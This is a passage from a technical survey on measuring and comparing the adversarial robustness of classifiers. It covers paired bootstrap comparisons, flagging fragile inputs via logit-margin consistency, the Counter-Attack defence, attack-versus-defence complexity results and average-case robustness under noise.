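| Network | Weight on clean images | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 92.08 | 86.44 | 66.69 | 43.45 |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 92.77 | 87.01 | 66.83 | 44.85 |
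| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 | 94.19 | 88.98 | 69.40 | 48.27 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 94.56 | 88.49 | 68.87 | 46.63 |

The larger network follows the expected trade-off, gaining 0.37 points of clean accuracy and losing 1.64 points at 8/255. The smaller network improved at every budget, so its first setting was worse in both clean accuracy and robustness. A classifier that is worse in both should be dropped from the comparison whatever the user's priorities. Su and colleagues recommend looking for the Pareto frontier, the set of classifiers that no other beats on both accuracy and robustness.

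The best choice along the frontier depends on how often attacks happen. If a share p of inputs is under attack, a classifier's overall accuracy is (1 − p) times its clean accuracy plus p times its robust accuracy. According to Bunzel, the best undefended CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, and the most robust defended one has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255. If the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall once p is above 5.9/(5.9 + 75.3), or about 7%. This threshold applies when all mistakes are equally harmful and every attacker has full access to the model. Where a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary error, the defended model is worth using at a much lower p.

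### A difference larger than chance

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give different distances. At 8/255, C4 leads C6 by 1.2 points, or 12 of 1,000 images. If the two networks were tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, so a gap of 1.2 could easily be due to chance.

Testing both classifiers on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If C4 alone is right on 56 images and C6 alone on 44, the standard error is about 1 point and the lead could still be luck. If the counts are 16 and 4, the standard error is about 0.45 points and the lead is probably real. The published accuracies are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell whether the lead is real.

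The same idea works for any index through the paired bootstrap:

1. Draw n inputs at random from the n test inputs, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the index of both classifiers on this same draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If it excludes zero, the lead is larger than chance would usually produce.

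With the distances of A and B above, A has the higher mean only because of its fifth input. Five draws with replacement miss that input with probability (4/5)⁵, or about 33%, and B then has the higher mean. These five inputs are therefore not enough evidence to call A more robust. On real data, this test also shows whether a few very robust inputs determine the ranking by mean distance.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of language models that identify a word's intended meaning, applies these methods to a leaderboard. It notes that two systems with largely overlapping confidence intervals can still differ reliably in a paired test. It also reports the range of ranks each system occupies across the bootstrap draws, and treats the systems at the top of its table as statistically indistinguishable. Robustness leaderboards could use the same methods, since they already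 test every model on the same images.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, measured how much robustness depends on the test set for small ensembles of decision trees. They made 100 alternative test sets by moving every input to a random point nearby, and computed robust accuracy exactly each time, so a weak search can't explain the variation. On a diabetes dataset with features scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker could change one feature by up to 0.03. When the inputs moved by up to 0.04 per feature, the ranges were:

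| Ensemble of 7 trees | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.688 to 0.727 | 0.630 to 0.701 |
| Robust training | 0.708 to 0.747 | 0.675 to 0.734 |

Robust accuracy varied more than clean accuracy in most tests. The ranges for the two ensembles overlap, so evaluating each on a different test set could rank the ordinary one higher.

The study used shifted copies of the same inputs rather than fresh samples, so it probably understates the role of chance. The diabetes figures move in steps of about 0.0065, which implies a test set of only about 154 people. For a fresh sample of that size, a robust accuracy of 0.65 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7.5 percentage points, which is wider than the range in the table.

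Calzavara and colleagues propose a stricter measure, resilience, which also requires the prediction to withstand attacks that start from any point near the input. If the attacker can change every feature by up to δ and "near" means within an ℓ∞ distance of r, resilience equals robust accuracy at a budget of δ + r, which the robustness curve already shows. Resilience adds information when the attacker is limited in other ways, such as being able to change only one feature.

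Resampling deals only with chance in the choice of inputs. A search that overstates A does so in every draw.

### A selection procedure

The following order puts cheap decisions before expensive ones.

1. Before running any attack, write down the norm or norms, the scaling of the features, the budgets that matter and how to weight them, and the lowest acceptable clean accuracy. Check the budgets against half the smallest distance between inputs of different classes.
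2. Measure clean accuracy and drop every classifier below the minimum.
3. Estimate distances for the rest on the same test inputs, with several attacks, keeping the smallest perturbation for each input. Count misclassified inputs as zero and failed searches as the cap, and report how many there were of each.
4. Look for signs of a failed search, especially a one-step or black-box attack that beats a stronger one. Increase the queries until the distances of every classifier stop shrinking, even if some classifiers need more than others.
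5. Plot the curves. If one is higher throughout the range that matters, it is the leading candidate. If they cross inside the range, use the weights from step 1.
6. Run a paired bootstrap on the difference in the chosen index. If the interval includes zero, treat the classifiers as tied and decide on accuracy, cost or speed.
7. Divide the winner's index by the runner-up's. A ratio close to 1 could come from a search that overstated the winner slightly more, so compare it with how far each estimate fell during the last increase in queries. Where the choice has serious consequences and the ratio is small, look for a certified lower bound on the winner or attack it with methods designed for its particular defence.

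## Flagging fragile instances

An index describes a classifier over many inputs. Someone who has to act on one prediction needs to know about that one input. An input x is a fragile instance for a classifier f, at a threshold ε, if

d(x; f) ≤ ε

Fragility has to be defined relative to a particular classifier. At an ℓ2 threshold of 0.5, the input (1, 1) from the earlier example is fragile for linear classifier A but not for B.

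A sensible threshold is based on something outside the classifier, such as the largest perturbation an attacker could plausibly make or the size of ordinary measurement error. If a bank records incomes to the nearest $1,000 and an extra $300 would turn a rejection into an approval, the decision may depend on rounding. A team with limited time for review can instead flag the 5% of inputs with the smallest distances, although that threshold doesn't correspond to any particular risk.

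An attack that succeeds within the threshold proves that an input is fragile, and a certified lower bound above the threshold proves that it isn't. If neither method settles the question, a cautious user treats the input as fragile.

A flag is a reason not to act on the prediction automatically. The system can pass the input to a person, decline to answer, or run a second model. A person is a good choice when the perturbations are too faint to affect human judgement. A second model helps only if the same perturbations don't fool it too. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) finds fragile predictions another way, by measuring how much the classifier, rather than the input, can change before the prediction does.

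### When nearly every input is fragile

Hart, Renau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep-Learning Algorithm-Selection Models by Evolving Adversarial Instances*, sorted a network's inputs into three groups by how hard it was to make the network err. Each input is a list of item sizes, between 20 and 100, for items that arrive one at a time and must be packed into bins of capacity 150. The networks they studied predict whether the first-fit or best-fit rule will pack the list better. First-fit puts each item into the first bin with room for it, and best-fit puts it into the bin where it leaves the least space.

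The researchers took lists that the network classified correctly and tried 500 random perturbations on each, adding −1, 0 or +1 to each item size. A list was "fragile" if any of these perturbations led to a wrong answer. On the remaining lists they ran an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of perturbations and repeatedly combines and mutates the better ones. They ran the search ten times per list, with 50 perturbations in each of 500 generations. A list was "perturbable" if the search found a perturbation that led to a wrong answer and "robust" if it did not.

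| Dataset | Items per list | Fragile | Perturbable | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS2 | 120 | 55.7% | 14.8% | 29.5% |
| DS4 | 250 | 97.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The DS4 network was slightly more accurate on test lists (95.5% versus 93.5%) and far more fragile. But its lists are twice as long, so a perturbation could change more items. Fragility also depended on the class. In DS2, about 90% of the lists that first-fit packs better were fragile, compared with 21% of those that best-fit packs better.

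All three groups have the same ℓ∞ budget, because no perturbation changes an item by more than 1, so the groups aren't ranges of distance. "Fragile" means that random guessing was enough to find an error. Hart and colleagues also count some errors in which the prediction stays the same but becomes wrong, because changing the item sizes can change which rule packs better. In one DS2 experiment, this was the only kind of error found for 61% of the lists on which the evolutionary search succeeded. Their groups therefore reflect the third definition of distance, which Diochnos and colleagues favour, and may differ from groups based on changes of prediction.

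Flagging fragile lists would be useless for the DS4 network, because a reviewer would have to look at 97 out of 100 lists and might as well drop the network. Ordinary image classifiers have the same problem. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Siedel and colleagues tested had no robust accuracy at 8/255, so that threshold would flag every image.

A lower threshold could flag only the most fragile 5% of images. That ranking would be meaningful, but the other 95% would still be open to an attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255. Flags can separate inputs only if the classifier is already fairly robust. If a CIFAR-10 network has 67.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, at most 32.3% of its images are fragile under the same attacks, and a person or a slower model might handle those.

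### Margin consistency

Running a strong attack on every new input is slow. The logit margin costs nothing extra because the classifier computes the logits anyway. Ngnawé and colleagues studied when it can replace the distance for flagging. They call a classifier margin-consistent if, for every two inputs x₁ and x₂,

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂)

where d is the true distance and m is the logit margin. The two quantities can be on completely different scales, but they have to put the inputs in the same order.

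Their theorem shows that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for flagging fragile inputs without error. A classifier is margin-consistent if and only if, for every distance threshold ε, some logit-margin threshold λ separates the fragile inputs from the rest.

For the first half, we can choose λ for any finite set of inputs as the logit margin of the fragile input with the largest distance. Every other fragile input has a distance no larger than this one's, so by consistency its logit margin is at most λ. Every input that isn't fragile has a larger distance and therefore a logit margin above λ.

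The second half follows from a single pair in the wrong order:

| Input | Distance | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 2 |
| Q | 0.05 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.03, only P is fragile. Flagging P requires a λ of at least 2, which also flags Q. So no λ flags only P, and one such pair is enough to break the guarantee.

The table shows how an ordinary classifier can fail the condition. If the logit gap shrinks at a rate of 100 per unit of distance near P and 20 near Q, the distances are 2/100 = 0.02 and 1/20 = 0.05, so P is closer to the decision boundary even though its logit margin is larger. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves a version of the earlier Lipschitz bound, which also divides the logit margin by a local rate. The logit margin alone orders inputs correctly only if the local rate doesn't vary enough between them to reverse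 the order.

A limit on the rate for the whole classifier doesn't ensure this, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out. P and Q both respect a limit of 100 and are still in the wrong order. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves that if no class score changes by more than some amount, the lead of the true class shrinks by at most twice that amount. A lead of 3 therefore survives any score changes below 1.5, but this result doesn't show how far the input has to move to change a score by 1.5.

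Ngnawé and colleagues offer a hypothesis about when consistency should hold. The last layer of a network is linear, so the linear formula gives the exact distance to the boundary in the space of that layer's inputs, called features. If the weight vectors of the classes are equally far apart, this distance is proportional to the logit margin. If the earlier layers also stretch distances by about the same factor everywhere, at least in directions that lead to the boundary, the order of the images by distance to the boundary carries over to the features and then to the logit margins.

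Their measurements fit the first part of this account. On most networks, using the exact feature-space distance instead of the logit margin changed the results very little. Distances in the image also correlated with distances in the features, which correlated with logit margins.

### Testing margin consistency on defended networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, all trained to resist attack. They estimated the ℓ∞ distance of each of the 10,000 test images with the FAB attack, described earlier, without capping the size of the perturbation. They then used Kendall's τ to compare the order of the images by distance with their order by logit margin. Kendall's τ is the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so a τ of 1 means perfect agreement. With no ties, a τ of 0.74 means that 87% of pairs are in the same order.

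In the paper's table, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 networks, although the text gives the highest value as 0.86. The other two, DI0 and XU80, both CIFAR-10 networks, had a τ of only 0.28 and 0.43.

They also measured how well the logit margin identifies fragile images, meaning those with an estimated distance of at most 8/255. One measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random fragile image has a smaller logit margin than a random non-fragile one, so guessing scores 50%. The other is the false-alarm rate when λ is high enough to catch 95% of the fragile images. The table lists six of the networks.

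| Network | Dataset | Robust accuracy | τ | AUROC | False alarms at 95% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | CIFAR-10 | 41.4% | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| XU80 | CIFAR-10 | 63.9% | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| MR0 | CIFAR-10 | 39.1% | 0.68 | 93.0% | 29.8% |
| MD0 | CIFAR-10 | 36.9% | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% |
| CU80 | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 0.73 | 96.9% | 17.9% |
| RA11 | CIFAR-100 | 28.9% | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% |

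Robust accuracy doesn't predict consistency. The logit margin of XU80, the third most robust CIFAR-10 network, was nearly useless for catching 95% of the fragile images, while MD0, the least robust of the 19, did well. Both failures came from training methods designed to enlarge the distances directly, which may be a coincidence. A user has to test each network before relying on its logit margins.

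The threshold λ also has to be set separately for each network. The value that caught 95% of fragile images was 1.20 for one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 for another, which is unsurprising because the scale of the logits can change without moving the decision boundary.

The results extended to larger images and another norm. On five ImageNet networks, tested at 4/255 with 1,000 images, τ ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. On ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for the ℓ2 norm, τ ranged from 0.66 to 0.80, with false-alarm rates between 5.5% and 21.9%.

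For the two networks that failed, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small second network that takes the features and predicts the distance. They used 5,000 training images, holding back 1,000 for validation, and estimated the distances with an attack. They call the second network's output a pseudo-margin.

| Network | τ, logit margin | τ, pseudo-margin | False alarms, logit margin | False alarms, pseudo-margin |
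|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 82.6% | 51.1% |
| XU80 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 83.4% | 33.0% |

The improvement shows that these networks' features contain information about distance that the logit margin does not capture. But a 51% false-alarm rate is still high, and using the pseudo-margin first requires running thousands of attacks.

Logit margins can also reduce the number of images that must be attacked to measure a classifier's robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 random test images and chose the margin threshold λ that best reproduced robust accuracy on them. They then counted the images in the full test set that the network classified correctly with a margin above λ. The resulting estimate was close to the robust accuracy on all 10,000 images for the consistent networks, but not for DI0 and XU80.

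All these results use an attack's estimates as the true distances. If FAB overstates the distance of a fragile image, a correct flag on that image counts as a false alarm. Networks that mask their gradients are a larger problem. FAB was nearly useless on k-winners-take-all in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, and a logit margin calibrated against such estimates would inherit their errors. Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge that a network can be checked for margin consistency only if an attack works on enough of its inputs. They also warn that very long training might destroy the property, because it pulls the features of each class towards a single point.

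### Later work on margin consistency

Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues applied the idea to pathology in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026). Their networks classify microscope slides of lung tumours into five subtypes. Each slide is too large to process whole, so the networks process small patches and combine their features into one description of the slide, giving more weight to informative patches. Training gave more weight to slides with small logit margins.

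Sabouri Rad and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation between the logit margin and the margin in feature space, and present it as support for margin consistency. But the last layer computes the logits from the features, so the two margins are closely related whatever happens in the earlier layers. The researchers ran no attack and estimated no distances in image space, so they didn't test the property that Ngnawé and colleagues defined.

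In the study, accuracy was about 95% to 96% on slides from the original source, but it fell by 15 to 22 points on slides from elsewhere, depending on the network. The researchers attribute much of the drop to differences in staining and scanners. Ngnawé and colleagues left inputs from a different source for future research, so it isn't clear whether a threshold λ set at one hospital would catch 95% of fragile slides at another. All the internal results also come from only 143 slides.

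Another way to flag fragile inputs with little compute is to alter each input in several fixed or random ways and count how often the prediction changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) explains that an alteration changes the prediction when it raises another class's logit, relative to the top logit, by more than the gap between them. If an alteration shifted the logits by the same amounts on every input, whether it changed a prediction would depend only on the gaps in the original logits. The count can therefore add information beyond those gaps only because the shifts vary from input to input.

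### How many flags are correct

The share of a detector's flags that are right depends on how common fragile inputs are, as well as on its hit rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 inputs are fragile, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 20%, which is typical of the better networks above. It would correctly flag 285 fragile inputs and wrongly flag 140 others, so about 67% of its flags would be right.

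| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Not fragile | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

Of the 425 flagged inputs, 285 (67%) are fragile, so about a third of the reviewers' time goes to inputs that didn't need review. Of the 575 inputs that pass, 15 (2.6%) are fragile.

Changing the base rate or the false-alarm rate changes these figures a great deal:

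| Fragile inputs per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Flagged | Share of flags that are fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20% | 425 | 67% |
| 300 | 82.6% (DI0) | 863 | 33% |
| 50 | 20% | 238 | 20% |
| 900 | 20% | 875 | 98% |

At DI0's false-alarm rate, a flagged input is barely more likely to be fragile than a random one. If 50 inputs are fragile, four out of five flags are wrong, even though the detector is as good as before. If 900 are fragile, nearly every flag is right, but the detector flags almost every input.

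Running an attack on the flagged inputs improves the first case. A successful perturbation proves that an input is fragile, so the attack can confirm up to 285 of the 425 flags. Reviewers see only the confirmed ones, and the system runs 425 attacks instead of 1,000. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the logit margin this way, as a filter to decide which inputs get a thorough attack or formal verification. The 15 fragile inputs that the filter misses are never attacked.

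### Attacking every input at prediction time

If there is enough compute, the filter can be dropped. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proposes Counter-Attack, which attacks each incoming input before the classifier's answer is used. If the attack finds a perturbation within ε that changes the prediction, the system flags the input and either rejects it or passes it to a slower, more robust classifier, such as a person.

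The method protects against tampering because distance is the same in both directions. Suppose an attacker takes a genuine input x and finds x′, within ε of x, with a different prediction. When x′ arrives, the system searches within ε of x′. Since x is in that region and its prediction differs, the search succeeds and the system flags x′. The defender doesn't need to know x or how the attacker found x′.

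This guarantee requires an exact search, such as the integer-programming method used for verification. An ordinary attack flags only fragile inputs but may miss some, while certified lower bounds catch every fragile input but also flag some that aren't fragile. Marro and Lombardi suggest combining the two.

An ℓ∞ check at ε also covers tampering of ℓ2 size up to ε, because such tampering can't change any single feature by more than ε. It doesn't stop an attacker who wants the system to refuse, since moving inputs close to the boundary triggers flags, and enough flags could overwhelm the reviewers.

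Computing exact distances takes a lot of compute, even for small networks. Marro and Lombardi did it for about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, on nine networks per dataset. Together with the attacks and test runs, this took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one core-hour for each image on each network. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, while a WideResNet-28-10, common on RobustBench, has about 36 million.

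Ordinary attacks took much less computation. A pool of seven simple methods, including DeepFool, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, took about eight hours on one desktop computer with fast settings, or roughly 0.7 seconds per image and network. The distances it found were on average 4.65% too high on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. These errors were regular enough that a straight line fitted to the estimated and exact distances explained about 99% of the variation.

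Raising the threshold can correct for regular errors in the estimates. Suppose an image's true distance is 0.0310 and the pool's estimate is 4% too high, at 0.0322. The image wrongly passes at a threshold of 8/255, or 0.0314. Raising the threshold for estimates by 5%, to 0.0329, would flag the image, but it would also flag some inputs that aren't fragile, so a flag would no longer prove fragility.

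The small errors support using attacks to measure robustness, but they come from favourable conditions. The networks were small and shallow, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 ones had accuracies between 48% and 56%. Marro and Lombardi also excluded the images for which the solver couldn't find the exact distance (12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images). None of the networks used a defence that masks gradients, which would probably make the errors much larger.

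### Why attacking may be easier than defending

Marro and Lombardi developed Counter-Attack to illustrate a theoretical result. They compare the questions that an attacker and a defender have to answer about a ReLU network:

- Attacker: is there a perturbation within ε that changes the prediction?
- Defender, during training: are there weights for which every perturbation within ε leaves the prediction unchanged?

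The attacker's question is NP-complete. This sharpens the earlier result by Katz and colleagues, which covered a broader set of questions about ReLU networks. The defender's question is among the hardest in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, even if the network has to be robust on only one input. Anyone can check a proposed perturbation by running the network once, but checking proposed weights means ruling out every perturbation, which is as hard as attacking. Most complexity theorists believe that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

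Checking inputs at prediction time reverses which side has the harder problem. The defender only has to decide whether some perturbation within ε changes the prediction. An attacker who wants to get past the check with a perturbation larger than ε needs an altered input that is misclassified and whose prediction stays the same under every perturbation within ε. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such an input exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

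Marro and Lombardi see the first result as a reason why defences keep failing. It plausibly contributes, but the failures that Athalye and colleagues documented had more immediate causes, such as defences that spoiled the gradients attackers used. The theorems concern the worst case, showing that some networks are hard to train robustly or hard to attack. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles and are unlike any that people would train on photographs. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge this, and they expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool when the attacker can make perturbations much larger than ε. The defender also has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

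### Fragile inputs and wrong predictions

It is tempting to read a flag as a sign that the prediction is probably wrong. Several studies do find that errors gather near the boundary:

- *Images.* *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that images a network misclassifies tend to lie significantly closer to its boundary than images it gets right.
- *Alloys.* In *Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys* (2026), a support vector machine's errors had a median score of 0.745 in absolute value, compared with 1.233 for its correct predictions. The score is proportional to the distance from the boundary in the classifier's feature space.
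- *DNA.* *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (2022) examined 5,869 short DNA sequences that a classifier had assigned to viruses. It counted a sequence as on the boundary if a neighbouring sequence gets a different class. Of the wrongly classified sequences, 64.66% were on the boundary, compared with 22.81% of the correctly classified ones.

These figures give the share of errors that are fragile. A user with a flagged input needs to know the share of fragile inputs that are errors, which can be estimated from the DNA figures. There were 1,791 sequences on the boundary, and the two percentages together imply about 1,081 errors in total.

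| | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the boundary | 699 | 1,092 | 39% |
| Elsewhere | 382 | 3,696 | 9% |

Fragile sequences were about four times as likely as the others to be misclassified, but 61% of them were still classified correctly. Refusing to classify them would cut the error rate from 18% to 9% but would also discard 1,092 correct predictions. Reversing the fragile predictions would increase the error rate, since most of them were correct.

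Ngnawé and colleagues point out that an input's distance to the classifier's boundary is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong, so the link between fragility and error has to come from the data. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) suggests one source, using a task where the correct boundary is known: deciding whether a drawn curve crosses itself. Of the curves that the classifiers got wrong, 53% lay very close to the true boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary samples. Such inputs are hard for anyone to classify, and a good classifier's own boundary is likely to pass near them.

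Fragility should be less closely linked to error when a classifier's decision boundary lies close to every input. On an ordinary image network with 95% clean accuracy and a threshold of 8/255, every image is flagged as fragile but only 5% are misclassified, so the flag doesn't help identify errors.

### Distance from the boundary and tampering

It may also be unsafe to infer that an input far from the boundary hasn't been tampered with. The inference has some support from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful perturbation and so produce inputs just past the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the logit margins of perturbed images found by FAB. For MD0, 99% of them had a margin of at most 0.06, far below the flagging threshold of 11.04. Every network they listed showed the same pattern, though some had a narrower gap, such as 1.64 against 3.01.

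However, an attacker has no reason to stop at the boundary, and Biggio and colleagues advised against doing so in 2013. A system that flags inputs within 0.03 of a flat boundary would flag a genuine input that is 0.02 from it.

| Size of the attacker's perturbation | Distance past the boundary | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 0.001 | yes |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | no |

The first two rows illustrate Counter-Attack's guarantee. If an input's true distance exceeds ε, no perturbation of size ε or less can have changed its prediction. This inference is valid when the distance is exact and the perturbation is no larger than ε. It fails in the third row, where the perturbation is 2ε.

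Flagging can also fail within the threshold when the system relies on logit margins. Many attacks try to make a wrong class win by as much as possible, which raises the logit margin. If a network's logit margins don't agree perfectly with distances to the boundary, an attacker could look for a point that is close to the boundary but has a large margin. Ngnawé and colleagues left specially crafted inputs for future research. In some of Hart and colleagues' runs, changing item sizes by at most 1 took the network from a confident correct answer to a confident wrong one within a few generations.

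Some detectors make a similar inference from instability. *AEGIS* (2026), a system for spotting tampered images from vision sensors, flips, blurs and compresses an image, among other alterations, and uses the number of times the predicted class changes as one of its signals. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this signal can miss some adversarial images. The study used PGD to push CIFAR-10 images into chosen wrong classes with perturbations of up to 16/255, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured them. Of these images, 95.1% kept the attacker's label, so they would have looked stable by a count of changed predictions. This isn't a direct test of AEGIS, because the network had seen the same alterations in training and AEGIS combines several signals.

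Fragility is also poor evidence of tampering. In the example with 1,000 inputs, 300 genuine ones were fragile. If an attacker adds one tampered input that is also fragile, an exact check flags 301 inputs, only one of which was tampered with.

### Whether the same inputs are fragile for every model

Passing a flagged input to a second model works best if the two models are fragile on different inputs. Suppose each of four models is fragile on 30% of inputs. The share of inputs that are fragile for all four is only 0.8% if the four sets are independent, but 30% if they are identical.

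Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, separate inputs that are attackable for every model in a group from those attackable for only one. In a follow-up on text classifiers, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), they define attackability by the size of the smallest successful perturbation and find that an input is less likely to be attackable for every model as the group grows. Some fragility is therefore specific to a model. In both papers, they train detectors on several models and test them on one not used in training. They expect the detectors to do best on inputs that are attackable for every model, since those are the ones the detectors learn to recognise.

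Crawford and colleagues studied the perturbations instead of the inputs. They trained several copies of a network from different random starting weights, attacked one copy, and checked whether the perturbed images also changed the output of the others. With ordinary training, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations at small budgets barely affected the other copies. At larger budgets, most successful perturbations affected the other copies too, because they altered patterns in the data that all the copies had learned to use.

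When the threshold is small, a second copy of the network would often give the original answer on an image that an attacker had prepared for the first copy, but at a larger threshold it would often make the same mistake. A perturbation that fails on the second copy doesn't show that the input is robust for that copy, since a different perturbation of the same size may change its prediction. An attacker who knows about both copies can also look for a perturbation that fools both.

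A flag applies only to the model it was computed for. Retraining the network, even with the same data and settings, can change which inputs are fragile, so the distances and the threshold λ have to be estimated again.

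## What the smallest perturbation leaves out

Even if attacks measured the distance of every input exactly, those distances would leave out some important facts about the classifier.

Suppose two inputs in a plane, U and V, are each at a true distance of exactly 1 from the nearest point with a different prediction. Near U, the prediction changes only inside a disc of radius 0.1 whose closest edge is 1 away, while near V it changes at every point farther away than 1. Among random points within 1.41 of each input, about 0.5% of those around U get a different prediction, compared with 50% of those around V.

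An attacker who can search for perturbations needs only one that works, so U and V are equally vulnerable. But with a noisy sensor, V's prediction is about 100 times as likely to change as U's.

### Average-case robustness

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, measure this difference as the probability that random noise leaves the prediction unchanged:

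p(x) = P[f(x + noise) = f(x)]

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every feature. Randomized smoothing estimates the same kind of share by counting how many noisy copies of an input the classifier assigns to the top class.

For a linear classifier with two classes, p(x) contains no more information than the ℓ2 distance d, because p(x) = Φ(d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. The input (3, 2) from the first worked example has a distance of 2.4, so its prediction survives 99.2% of the time at σ = 1 and 88.5% at σ = 2. Both measures therefore rank the inputs of such a classifier in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the boundary bends or there are more than two classes.

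With more than two classes, the probability that noise leaves the prediction unchanged depends on the angles between the boundaries. Suppose two rival classes each have a flat boundary 1.28σ away, so that noise crosses each one 10% of the time. The prediction stays the same 81% of the time if the boundaries are at right angles, 90% if they coincide, and 80% if they lie on opposite sides of the input. For linear classifiers, Han and colleagues derive the exact probability from a multivariate normal distribution that depends on these angles.

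For a neural network, the simplest method is to add noise to the input about 10,000 times and count how often the prediction stays the same. Han and colleagues propose two faster estimators. The Taylor estimator treats the network as linear around the input, as DeepFool does at each step. The MMSE estimator averages the logit gaps and gradients over about five noisy copies, so its linear approximation fits the whole neighbourhood better. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, counting took 20 minutes on a graphics card, the Taylor estimator 2 seconds and the MMSE estimator 6 seconds. These times imply speed-ups of about 600 and 200, although the paper's text gives 35 and 17.

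Both estimates were close to the counted values when σ was small and became less accurate as it grew. Unlike counting, which needs only predictions, they also depend on gradients, so gradient masking could distort them just as it distorts the results of attacks.

In CIFAR-10, the images most vulnerable to noise tended to have muted colours and an object that resembled its background. The classifier was also much more robust on some classes, such as frogs, than on others, such as airplanes. Han and colleagues trained a small network to separate images with high and low average-case robustness, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of network was right only 58% of the time when separating images by the classifier's confidence. They conclude that average-case robustness identifies noise-prone images better than confidence does, but the test shows only that average-case robustness is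 easier to recognise from the image.

Han and colleagues consider the worst-case distance better suited to security, and average-case robustness better suited to understanding and debugging a model.

### Why noise must be larger by a factor of about √d

Random noise lies mostly in directions that don't affect a linear classifier's score. With d features, a random step of length r typically moves an input only about r/√d towards or away from the flat boundary, so random noise typically has to be about √d times as long as the smallest perturbation to change the prediction.

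Fawzi and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers. If random perturbations may flip a prediction at most 1% of the time, the average noise radius is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the average distance. For a 2,500-pixel image, it is at least 15 times the average distance.

They also measured both quantities for support vector machines that separate handwritten fours from fives. They scaled every image to an ℓ2 length of 1.

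| Classifier | Test error | Average estimated distance | Average noise radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |

The linear classifier kept its prediction under noise about as long as the image, but a well-chosen perturbation one-twelfth that length changed it. The ratios for the two curved classifiers are similar, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

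A fourth type of support vector machine, with a radial basis function kernel, had the largest average distance, 0.32. Fawzi and colleagues gave no noise radius for it because such classifiers often assign small regions of the space to one class and everything else to the other. For an input in the larger region, noise of any strength may change the prediction less than 1% of the time. U also has a finite distance, but random noise almost never changes its prediction.

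### Accidents that happen to one prediction

Equal Gaussian noise in every feature is a rough model of the errors in real data. A temperature sensor may be less accurate in hot weather, and a percentage can't fall below zero. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, let the likely errors differ from input to input. Their "real-world robustness" is the probability that those errors leave a prediction unchanged. To estimate it, a user writes a program that draws plausible erroneous versions of the input, runs the classifier on many of them and counts how often the prediction stays the same.

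Robustness measures could be useful to an insurer when a rejected applicant challenges its decision. The insurer would like to show that slightly different data wouldn't have changed the result, and it could have a person review the less robust decisions beforehand.

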